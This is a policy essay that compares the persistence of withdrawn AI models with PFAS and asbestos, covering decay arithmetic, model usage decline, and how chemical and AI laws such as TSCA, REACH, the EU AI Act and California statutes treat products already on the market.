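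*Presence of Legacy and Emerging PFAS in Human Liver Specimens* reports large declines in the PFAS its researchers tested for in American livers between 2000 and 2024. But in eight of the samples, total organofluorine was about 13 times the amount those chemicals could account for. Pennoyer, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unknown Organofluorine Mixtures in U.S. Adult Serum* that many common medicines contain fluorine, so some of the excess may not come from PFAS pollution.

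A regulator who withdrew an AI model could misread the results in the same way. If downloads of the model fell by 90% because its users had moved to another with the same dangerous ability, the withdrawal would look successful, but the danger would have hardly changed. To avoid this mistake, the regulator would have to count the use of every model with that ability, much as the organofluorine test adds up PFAS regardless of which compounds they are.

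Many scientists want governments to regulate PFAS as a class, and the European Union is considering such a restriction. An equivalent AI rule would cover any model that scored above a threshold on a test of hacking or biological knowledge. It would be harder to write than a chemical rule because chemists can detect the fluorine in a molecule, whereas a model's measured abilities depend on who tests it and how hard they try.

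### The cost of cleaning up

Water Online (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that PFAS pollution will cost Europe about €440 billion by 2050 if it continues at current levels. Stopping releases at the source by 2040 would save €110 billion. Horel and Aubert (2026), in *PFAS*, report that the Commission's other scenarios range from €330 billion to €1.7 trillion. The health cost estimates include only a handful of the thousands of PFAS, so the true cost could be higher.

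Removing PFAS from drinking water to meet existing EU rules cost an estimated €3.8 billion in 2024, according to *New Commission study highlights staggering societal costs of PFAS* (2026) by EurEau, the federation of European water services. Removing the smallest PFAS molecules too would add €14–15 billion a year.

Another study modelled the clean-up of PFAS in soil, landfills, wastewater and drinking water across the EU. Dealing with the older PFAS would cost between €1.1 billion and €6 billion a year if emissions had already stopped, according to *Less than two per cent of PFAS emissions can be removed*, by NGI, a Norwegian research institute that worked on the study. With newer PFAS still entering the environment, the cost could reach €200 billion a year. Spending that much would still deal with less than 2% of current emissions, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *€200bn-a-year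 PFAS clean-up effort could only address less than 2% of emissions*.

With AI models too, a regulator who wanted to reduce the number of copies would have to cut off the easy sources first. Deleting a file takes little effort, but finding the people who have it takes a lot, and the search would be largely wasted if anyone could still download the model from a popular hub.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking stock

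If a stock falls by the same proportion each year, a simple equation describes it:

S(t) = S0 · 2^(−t/h)

Here S0 is the stock at the start, S(t) is what remains after t years, and h is the halving time. After one halving time half is left, after two a quarter, and after ten about a thousandth. Given two measurements, anyone can work backwards to the halving time:

h = t ÷ log2(S0 ÷ S(t))

PFOS levels in American women fell by a factor of about 10.4 (24 ÷ 2.3), or 3.4 halvings, between surveys about 18.6 years apart. The halving time was therefore around 5.5 years. The same calculation works for the other records.

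| What researchers measured | Change | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS in 17 Tokyo women, after their water source changed | Two tests, three years apart | 3.9 years |
| PFOS in American women | Down 90% in about 18.6 years | About 5.5 years |
| Ten older PFAS in American blood samples | Down more than 80% in 18 years | Under 7.8 years |
| Organofluorine in pilot whales | Down more than 60% in 12 years | Under 9.1 years |

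The last two halving times are upper limits because the sources give only a minimum for the fall. For example, an 86% fall in the American samples would mean a halving time of 6.3 years.

PFOS fell more slowly across the American population than in the Tokyo women, probably in part because Americans kept taking in small doses from food, dust and water. While exposure continues, the level settles above zero, at the point where the body eliminates as much each year as it takes in.

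Files need one more term, because people can copy them. Let c be the number of new copies that each existing copy gives rise to in a year, on average, and d the rate at which people delete or lose them. Then:

S(t) = S0 · e^((c − d)t), where d = 0.69 ÷ h

The stock shrinks only if deletion outpaces copying. Suppose half of all copies would disappear every two years if nobody shared the file, which makes the deletion rate d about 0.35 per year. The stock would hold steady if roughly one holder in three passed the file to one new person each year. If one in two did, the stock would double about every four and a half years.

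PFAS have no equivalent of c. A polluted stream can carry the chemicals elsewhere, but the total amount stays the same unless someone makes more.

A ban on distribution lowers c, and a request to delete raises d. This favours hub removal, because most people get models from a public page. If removing the page cut c from 0.5 to 0.1, the stock would halve about every three years instead of doubling. The gain would last only until someone put up another popular page.

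Even if nobody made new copies, a stock of 200,000 copies with a halving time of two years would take about 35 years to fall to one. The equation is crude because it assumes that all copies are equally likely to vanish. A copy in a forgotten backup is probably safer than one on a busy laptop, which would make the last few copies last even longer.

### How quickly people stop using old models

Model weights do not decay or dilute. A model file stored properly in 2023 gives the same answers today, as long as someone can still run the software. Because copies last while use usually falls as better models appear, the number of copies may be a poor measure of how much people use a model.

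There are few public figures on this decline. Downloads of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell 37% between April and November 2025, which implies that they halve about every ten months, several times faster than in any of the PFAS records. At that rate, people and programs would still be downloading the model about 40,000 times a month in November 2030, eight years after its release.

Two readings from one page are too few for a forecast, and the difference between them may only mean that one large program stopped fetching the file automatically. Still, the figures suggest that a popular model can keep many users for years after it has become poor by current standards.

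Models that run on a company's servers can lose their users much faster. GPT-4o's share of ChatGPT's daily users fell to almost nothing within six months of GPT-5's launch, partly because OpenAI had made the newer model the default for everyone. A company can't change the default for people who run a model at home.

Models inside products may stay in use the longest. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and six years later it was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. It sorts and searches text cheaply, and a company whose software does that well enough has little reason to replace it. Companies that had bought software containing a renamed model would not know they had anything to withdraw. A model in a camera or medical device that never receives updates could last as long as the device, just as old CFCs stay in a wall until someone demolishes it.

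Early figures can mislead when some users leave a model quickly and others slowly. Suppose 95% of a model's use comes from people who move quickly to newer models, and this use halves every six months. The other 5% comes from products built on the model, where use halves every five years. After three years, total use has fallen by about 95%, but products account for more than two-thirds of what remains, so the decline from then on is much slower. A regulator who extrapolated from the first year's figures would have expected almost all use to end within those three years.

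For a faulty model, such as one that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, these remaining products are the main concern. The people affected may never have chosen the model or heard of it. But the products' suppliers are ordinary businesses, so a regulator can find them and order them to replace the model.

### Whether an old model becomes harmless

Deliberate misuse does not depend on how many people still use a model, because a criminal group needs only one working copy. Whether an old model stays dangerous in the group's hands depends on what the model can do and how the world changes around it.

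The optimistic view is that defences catch up. Suppose a model can find a certain kind of software flaw. Within a year or two, defenders have better models that find the same flaws first, and software companies fix them. Attackers have better models too, so hardly anyone would still use the old one, and withdrawing it would prevent almost no harm. On this view, a regulator should worry about a model only for the first year or so after its release.

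This is probably right for well-maintained systems, but it is much less convincing for organisations that are slow to install software updates. If a model can break into 40,000 of a country's 100,000 small organisations when it is released, and that number halves each year as they update, 1,250 are still vulnerable after five years. The average organisation is far safer by then, but an attacker who can try all of them with little effort still has plenty of targets.

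New software also contains new flaws. An old model can't have learned about them in training, but its user can supply a description, as GLM-5.3's testers did with Firefox's published fixes. If an older model can build attacks from next year's fixes, repairing last year's flaws will not make it harmless. Only testing would show which older models can do this.

An old model can also become more capable after release, as people fine-tune it, connect it to better tools and write better prompts for it. Some PFAS behave a little like this. Manufacturers release "precursor" chemicals that later break down into more troublesome PFAS. Elsie Sunderland, a Harvard chemist who worked on the whale study, told Eos that precursors may be in the soil near their sources, changing very slowly. In both cases, a safety test at release would miss this kind of danger.

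Cheaper hardware could also widen access. Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home today, but in several years the same weights may run on equipment that a small company or determined hobbyist can afford.

Some dangers hardly depend on software defences. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would remain dangerous for as long as the pathogen did, because human immune systems can't be updated regularly as software can. Vaccine stockpiles and controls on materials would help, but they may not cover every disease. Similarly, an image generator from 2022 can still produce sexual images of people without their consent, and better computer security does nothing to help the victims.

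The more successfully governments control new AI models, the longer old ones matter. If an equally dangerous and more capable model is free to download, withdrawing the old one removes very little risk, which is the best argument against worrying about old models. But suppose controls succeed, and from 2027 every developer keeps models with strong hacking abilities on its own servers. The best open-weight model from 2026 would then remain the best tool a criminal could run privately, perhaps for many years.

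The risk from an old model is therefore likely to fall most over time where potential victims maintain their defences and attackers have better tools. A regulator could reasonably stop pursuing such a model after a few years. The same policy would be a mistake for a model that gave real help with biological weapons, because neither condition would be very reassuring.

### Data that could settle the question

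Police and security companies could record which model attackers used in each serious incident, and when it was released. After a few years, these records would show whether criminals mostly use models less than a year old or keep using older ones. The records would have gaps, because attackers often leave no trace of the model they used. Even if criminals mostly used new models, the old ones could still be dangerous, because criminals might return to them if new ones became harder to get.

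Annual tests of the same old models would deal with that problem. Each year, testers could take an open-weight model from, say, 2024, give it the best current tools and fine-tuning, and measure how often it broke into copies of the systems that hospitals and small firms were using. They could also run it with its original tools to separate improvements in defence from improvements in how people use the model. If its success rate with current tools fell steadily towards zero, the optimists would be right about hacking. If it stayed level or rose, a regulator would have reason to keep the model off the hubs even if few people still downloaded it.

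Tracking ordinary use requires a different kind of record. Hubs and cloud companies could publish monthly usage figures for each version of a model, including its known derivatives, and keep them for at least five years to show how slowly its use in products declines. An audit of a random sample of software products could show which models suppliers had built in and how old those models were. Companies could start keeping these records now, as the Faroese began freezing whale tissue in the 1980s, decades before Sun's team used it to study PFAS.

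## How laws treat products already on the market

A regulator may have no legal power over an old AI model, because new safety laws often exempt existing products permanently, until a fixed date, or only for certain purposes. The United States granted an especially broad exemption in 1976, when it let about 62,000 industrial chemicals stay on sale without review. The European Union later required companies to register existing chemicals in stages, and its AI Act combines several kinds of exemption.

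### Why lawmakers exempt older products

The usual argument for grandfathering is that people make decisions in reliance on existing law. A firm that buys a lawful machine and plans to use it for 20 years loses a lot of money if a new rule bans it after five. Many people also think it unfair to penalise someone for a decision that was legal at the time, and courts tend to be wary of laws that do so.

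Changing an old product can also cost more than designing a new one to the same standard. Putting sprinklers in a finished tower block means opening up ceilings and moving residents, while a builder can add them to a new block fairly cheaply. Retraining a leading AI model is very expensive, and some changes may be impossible. For example, a company that kept no record of its training data in 2023 may be unable to reconstruct that record.

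Agencies have limited staff, too. If a regulator had to approve every existing product on the day a law took effect, it would have to halt sales or approve products without examining them. Millions of AI models have already been published, so a regulator would at least need to decide which to examine first. Exemptions also help laws pass, because manufacturers are less likely to fight a bill that leaves their current products alone.

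The main objection to grandfathering is that it protects the oldest products, which often had the least testing. It also makes new products relatively expensive, so people keep old ones longer. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that strict emission standards for new American cars could increase pollution for a while, because higher prices would lead drivers to keep older, dirtier cars.

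American clean-air rules from the 1970s set standards for new power plants but left existing ones alone until their owners made a major modification. Many owners kept old coal plants running for decades and described large repairs as routine maintenance. In 1999 the government sued several power companies over work it considered major modifications.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company runs an exempt AI tool, and a newer model would make half as many dangerous mistakes and save €30,000 a year. If switching ends the exemption and compliance costs €100,000, the company would need more than three years to recover the money. It might well keep the old model, though it would switch at once if both models faced the same rules.

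This incentive matters less for people who use a chatbot directly. They usually switch to a new model because it is better, and its developer pays for compliance.

### How 62,000 chemicals stayed on sale

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals. The agency compiled an inventory of about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, which companies could keep selling without review. PFOS and PFOA were on the list. Companies had to notify the agency 90 days before making a chemical that was not on it.

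In theory the EPA could still act against an old chemical, but it had to gather the evidence itself. Before it could order a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, which was hard to do without the tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with it.

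GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that after three decades the EPA had required tests on about 200 of the original chemicals and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

The rules for new chemicals were not very demanding either. Companies had to submit the data they already had but did not have to produce any more, and only about 15% of their notices included health or safety tests. The law therefore favoured old chemicals less than it seems to on paper. Its bigger weakness was probably that a lack of data about a chemical's risks helped the seller, whether the chemical was old or new.

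A similar law for AI would let every published model stay available until a regulator proved it dangerous. AI regulators would have an advantage over the EPA because they could download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. But people keep modifying models, while a chemical on the inventory stays the same, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the original model's exemption also covered fine-tuned copies.

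### The asbestos ban that a court struck down

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes cancer, was the hardest test of the 1976 law. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering restrictions, and in 1989 it issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1996. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

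The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures, such as warning labels or workplace controls, before choosing a ban. They also thought the agency had given too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might stop a car less well.

The court also considered cost, calculating that for some products companies would spend $200–300 million over 13 years to save about seven lives, or roughly $30–40 million per life. The decision left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos and on a few products that had already mostly disappeared from the market. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the old law.

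The court's question about substitutes was fair, and a regulator who withdraws an AI model should ask it too. The demand to rule out every milder option was much harder to meet, because a company's lawyers can nearly always suggest another alternative beyond the few a regulator can test.

Although the ban failed, American asbestos consumption still fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, mostly because lawsuits and public fear drove customers away. Liability therefore did much of what the ban was meant to do. But the lawsuits targeted large companies with identifiable products, and a victim of a cyberattack would rarely know which copy of which AI model the attacker had used.

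### Compulsory reviews and missed deadlines

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act, which removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to judge whether a chemical was dangerous before considering costs. The act also required the agency to review existing chemicals and to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way by the end of 2019.

The timetable allows up to a year to choose a chemical, three years to evaluate it and two to write a rule, for a total of six years, or eight with extensions. In early 2023 GAO reported that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines, partly because it had not planned properly for the staff it needed. The EPA also typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within the required 90 days.

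When a shortage of staff delays reviews, old chemicals remain on sale while new ones stay off the market, which adds to the advantage that old products already have.

Around 42,000 chemicals on the inventory are still in active use. If the EPA evaluated 20 every three years, it would need 6,300 years to finish. Many are probably harmless and need no full evaluation, but evaluating even 1% of the list would take more than 60 years at that pace.

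In March 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Most vehicle brakes and gaskets containing it had to leave the market within months. Some chlorine plants got up to 12 years to replace their equipment, and sheet gaskets that were already installed could stay in place. The rule came 45 years after the agency first announced that it was considering restrictions.

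Companies challenged the new ban in the same appeals court that had struck down the old one. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan within weeks and the lawsuit resumed. The agency also restricted several solvents in 2024, including trichloroethylene, a degreaser that causes cancer. In 2025 it postponed some conditions in the trichloroethylene rule while courts considered challenges.

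None of this removes the asbestos already in American buildings. A separate EPA evaluation in 2024 found that this asbestos poses an unreasonable risk when someone disturbs it, for example during renovation.

### Europe's deadlines by tonnage

The European Union once had a similar exemption. From 1981, companies had to test new chemicals made in quantities as small as 10 kilograms a year, while about 100,000 older ones needed no such tests. The older chemicals made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. Companies introduced only about 3,000 new chemicals over the next two decades, and the European Commission blamed the system for discouraging safer replacements.

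A regulation called REACH replaced this system in 2007. Companies that made or imported a tonne or more of any chemical a year, old or new, now had to register it and supply safety data. They could not legally sell the chemical without registering it. Regulators no longer had to show a danger before asking for information.

Companies got time to register their existing chemicals, depending mainly on the amount each one made or imported:

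| Amount per company each year | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | November 2010 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | May 2013 |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | May 2018 |

The most worrying chemicals faced the first deadline at much lower amounts, with a threshold of one tonne for those that cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. The schedule therefore put the largest quantities and some of the worst dangers first, and gave small companies with minor products up to 11 years.

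In 2008, companies notified the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, of more than 140,000 chemicals. By the last deadline, they had registered about 21,500. Many companies had sent notifications only as a precaution, so the difference does not show how many chemicals REACH forced off the market. Registration produced a public database with far more information than the United States had obtained on its old chemicals.

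Under REACH, a company could submit a poor file, receive a registration number and carry on selling. A German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the registrations it examined for high-volume chemicals failed to meet the legal requirements. REACH initially required ECHA to check only 5% of registrations in each tonnage band, and the EU later raised this to 20%.

An AI regulator could copy the staged deadlines without the weak checks. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how much of a chemical people might encounter, but a regulator that ranked models by file size or number of users would miss a dangerous model that only a few criminals wanted. It would be better to base the first deadline on models' measured abilities and the later ones on their number of users.

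REACH also relies on having a company to hold responsible. Under a similar law for AI, nobody may be willing to register an open-weight model whose developer has closed down, even if people still run it.

### The proposed European ban on PFAS

In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed a much broader rule. It would ban the manufacture and sale of nearly all PFAS, the chemicals still in most people's blood decades after some manufacturers stopped making them. The proposal covers every use of every PFAS that does not fully degrade (De la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*).

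The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at around 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Many are still unregulated. The auditors also found that a third of EU member states carry out no checks to enforce existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

Two expert committees at ECHA assessed the proposal. The risk committee adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026 and concluded that current rules do not control PFAS emissions well enough. The socio-economic committee, which weighs benefits against costs, agreed a draft opinion on 10 March that supported a ban with exemptions for particular uses.

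Industry took a close interest. An earlier consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, and the one on the draft opinion drew another 3,511, about 600 of them from Japan. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the countries formally announced their plan in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

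The opinion is not yet law. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026) says the Commission must now draft an amendment, which member states will consider before the European Parliament and the Council scrutinise it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is expected in early 2027. The final text will specify which uses get derogations and for how long.

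The original proposal gave companies 18 months before the ban took effect. Uses without a ready substitute would get a further five or twelve years. If lawmakers keep those periods and adopt the rule in 2027, some uses could continue until about 2040. The ban would cover manufacture and sale, so people could also keep using non-stick pans they had already bought.

Some industries may get an exemption because nobody has examined them in detail. The committees assessed 14 sectors closely but not another eight, including military equipment, explosives, printing and machinery. In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee recommended a temporary exemption for every use in those eight sectors until somebody could evaluate them. The American decision of 1976 also kept products on sale for lack of information, but the European exemption would have an end date.

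The risk committee wanted to limit derogations to companies that label products, tell customers how to use and dispose of them safely, write plans for managing PFAS at each industrial site, and report to the authorities. The socio-economic committee supported these conditions but could not say whether they were proportionate, and it worried about enforcement.

Conditions like these could suit a withdrawn AI model that a few hospitals still needed. Each hospital would tell its supplier and the regulator where the model was running, report any serious errors, and set a date for replacing it. The regulator would then have a list of the copies still in important use, but the list would not include copies held by people who never applied.

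### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has no single rule for older products. The EU changed the Act's dates in July 2026 by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table is based on that law and the consolidated Article 111 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Product | On the market before | What the Act requires |
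|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system in a listed field, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Nothing until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same dates as other high-risk systems | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
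| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of its output by 2 December 2026 |

Older parts of the EU's large border and police databases have until the end of 2030.

Under the EU AI Act, general-purpose models get a grace period, while privately used high-risk systems can stay exempt permanently. This is strange, because the Act treats a system as high-risk when it can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Lawmakers were probably worried about the thousands of businesses that had bought high-risk systems in good faith, whereas only a few companies develop leading general-purpose models.

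The exemption for high-risk systems also covers copies that companies have not yet sold. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, other units of the same type and model also qualify. A company could sell its first copy of a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Factory capacity limits how many exempt machines a company can make, but a software company can supply as many copies as it likes.

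The Omnibus enlarged this exemption when it postponed the rules. High-risk systems originally had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to qualify. For systems in fields such as hiring, education and access to essential services, the deadline is now 16 months later. Systems that reach the market in those extra months can stay exempt indefinitely, so the delay may have effects for a decade.

The meaning of "significant change" is not entirely clear. The Act defines a related term, "substantial modification", which covers certain changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affect a system's compliance or alter its intended purpose (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). An introductory passage in the original Act treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. But an exempt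 system may never have had a conformity assessment, so officials would have no original plan to compare the change with.

Frequent small updates make it harder to tell when an exempt system has changed significantly. A company might change its system's instructions every week and retrain it slightly every month, without any single update looking significant. After two years, the system could behave quite differently from the one that qualified for the exemption. Officials would do better to compare the current version with the one on the market at the deadline, but they would need companies to keep a copy of the earlier version.

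Under Article 111, the Act's list of prohibited practices applies to older systems too. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. A provider that never intended its system to produce such material must still have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

The amending law allows for the possibility that a provider may be unable to fix copies it has given away. When users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given its system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The ban also covers businesses that use a system to make such images, however old the system is. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes hobbyists, though other criminal laws may apply to them.

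### One model, its update and its copies

Suppose a French company published the weights of a general-purpose model in February 2025. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data.

Suppose the company trains the model further and publishes an update in June 2026. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so the update would probably keep the 2027 deadline. A new model trained from scratch would have to comply as soon as the company released it. A developer therefore has some reason to keep extending an old model, much as power companies kept repairing old plants.

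The company may not have to rebuild the model in 2027. The guidelines do not require developers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where they cannot do so for past actions. Developers can also explain why they cannot supply some information about the training data. These concessions are sensible, but they mean an old model can comply with the Act and still be less well documented than a new one.

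Meanwhile, other people have made derivatives. The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 900 units, the threshold is 300. A hobbyist who uses 1 unit to compress the model and a law firm that uses 9 to fine-tune it are both below the threshold, so neither becomes responsible for a general-purpose model under the Act.

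A thousand derivatives of 9 units each would use 9,000 units in total, ten times as much as the original, but none would cross the threshold. The threshold spares small users a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes some of the modifications a regulator would most want to know about, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power.

A software company then builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants and starts selling it in October 2026. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk fields, but because the tool is on the market before December 2027, private employers can buy and use it without the high-risk requirements applying, as long as its design stays the same. If the company also offers the tool to public job centres, that version must meet the requirements by August 2030.

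In 2029 researchers discover that the model is dangerous, and the Commission uses Article 93 to have the developer withdraw it. The software company has to find another model. Replacing the central part of the tool would almost certainly be a significant change, so removing the dangerous model would end the company's exemption. The company would have a strong reason to keep using its copy of the withdrawn model, which still works.

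Lawmakers could avoid this by giving a company a year to comply after it replaces a model for safety reasons. Some companies would describe an ordinary upgrade as a safety measure, so the grace period should probably apply only when a regulator has asked the company to withdraw the original model.

### Existing models under American state laws

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

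Only some of SB 53's duties apply to existing models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so a model released in 2025 needs no report if it stays the same. But developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with no exception for older models. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

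This division is reasonable because a report on an unchanged model would add paperwork about a release that has already happened, while an incident can reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident, but it does not let the state order a developer to recall or switch off a model.

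New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and set to take effect in 2027, has broadly similar requirements but allows 72 hours to report an incident.

Another California law, AB 2013, explicitly covers products already released. Developers had until January 2026 to publish a summary of the training data for each generative AI system that was released since the start of 2022 and still available to Californians. Publishing a summary costs much less than changing a model, which may be why legislators were willing to include systems up to four years old.

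California's AI Transparency Act is closer to a recall, though it deals only with the labelling of AI-generated media. Large providers must build hidden labels into the images, video and audio their systems produce. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add these labels, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. From January 2027, websites that offer systems for download must not knowingly provide any that do not add the labels. The law appears to make no exception for older systems.

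A provider that revokes a licence has a legal claim against a business that keeps using its copy of the model, but revocation is hard to reconcile with licences such as Apache 2.0, which normally grant permission permanently. The duty on websites is easier to enforce because there are few of them.

### Choosing an exemption for a fast-changing product

Permanent exemptions for existing products work acceptably when those products wear out quickly and do little harm in the meantime. AI models only partly meet the condition of wearing out quickly, because products built on a model can stay in use for years after the model has fallen out of general use.

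How quickly people stop using a model also affects what a deadline can achieve. If a model's general use halved every ten months, as downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 seemed to, about 19% would remain after a two-year grace period like the one for general-purpose models. If its use inside products halved every five years, 76% of that use would remain after the same period. These rates are rough, and the second is only an assumption.

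| Type of exemption | Example | General use left when it ends | Use in products left when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | High-risk systems under the AI Act | It never ends | It never ends |
| Two-year deadline | General-purpose models under the AI Act | 19% | 76% |
| By use, for five years | PFAS derogations | No exemption for general use | 50% |

A two-year deadline therefore comes too late to affect most people who use a model directly. A grace period of perhaps six months would make more sense for a product replaced every few months, at least when the developer runs the model itself. A developer that could not meet the deadline could move its users to a newer model.

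Companies that build an AI model into their products need more time to replace it. A medical device maker, for example, may have to retest each device after changing the model, and a rushed replacement could introduce new faults. An exemption for specific uses suits these products best, provided that it has an end date and the company reports where the model is running. The model's other users would still face the short deadline.

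The deadline should be a fixed date that applies whether or not the product changes. A rule that applies only after a significant change gives AI companies a reason not to improve old models, which they would otherwise update constantly.

Short deadlines would be hard on small developers and on regulators, who could receive thousands of files in the same month. Staggering the deadlines helps, as it did under REACH. The most capable models could face the first deadline, and a student's small translation model might never need to register. Regulators would still have to examine a good share of the files, because companies have little reason to prepare them carefully if nobody reads them.

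For open-weight models, a deadline has to bind more than the developer. Lawmakers could require hubs to remove a model that missed its deadline and require cloud companies and product makers to stop using it. A business could then no longer defend using an unsafe model on the grounds that the model was released before the law.
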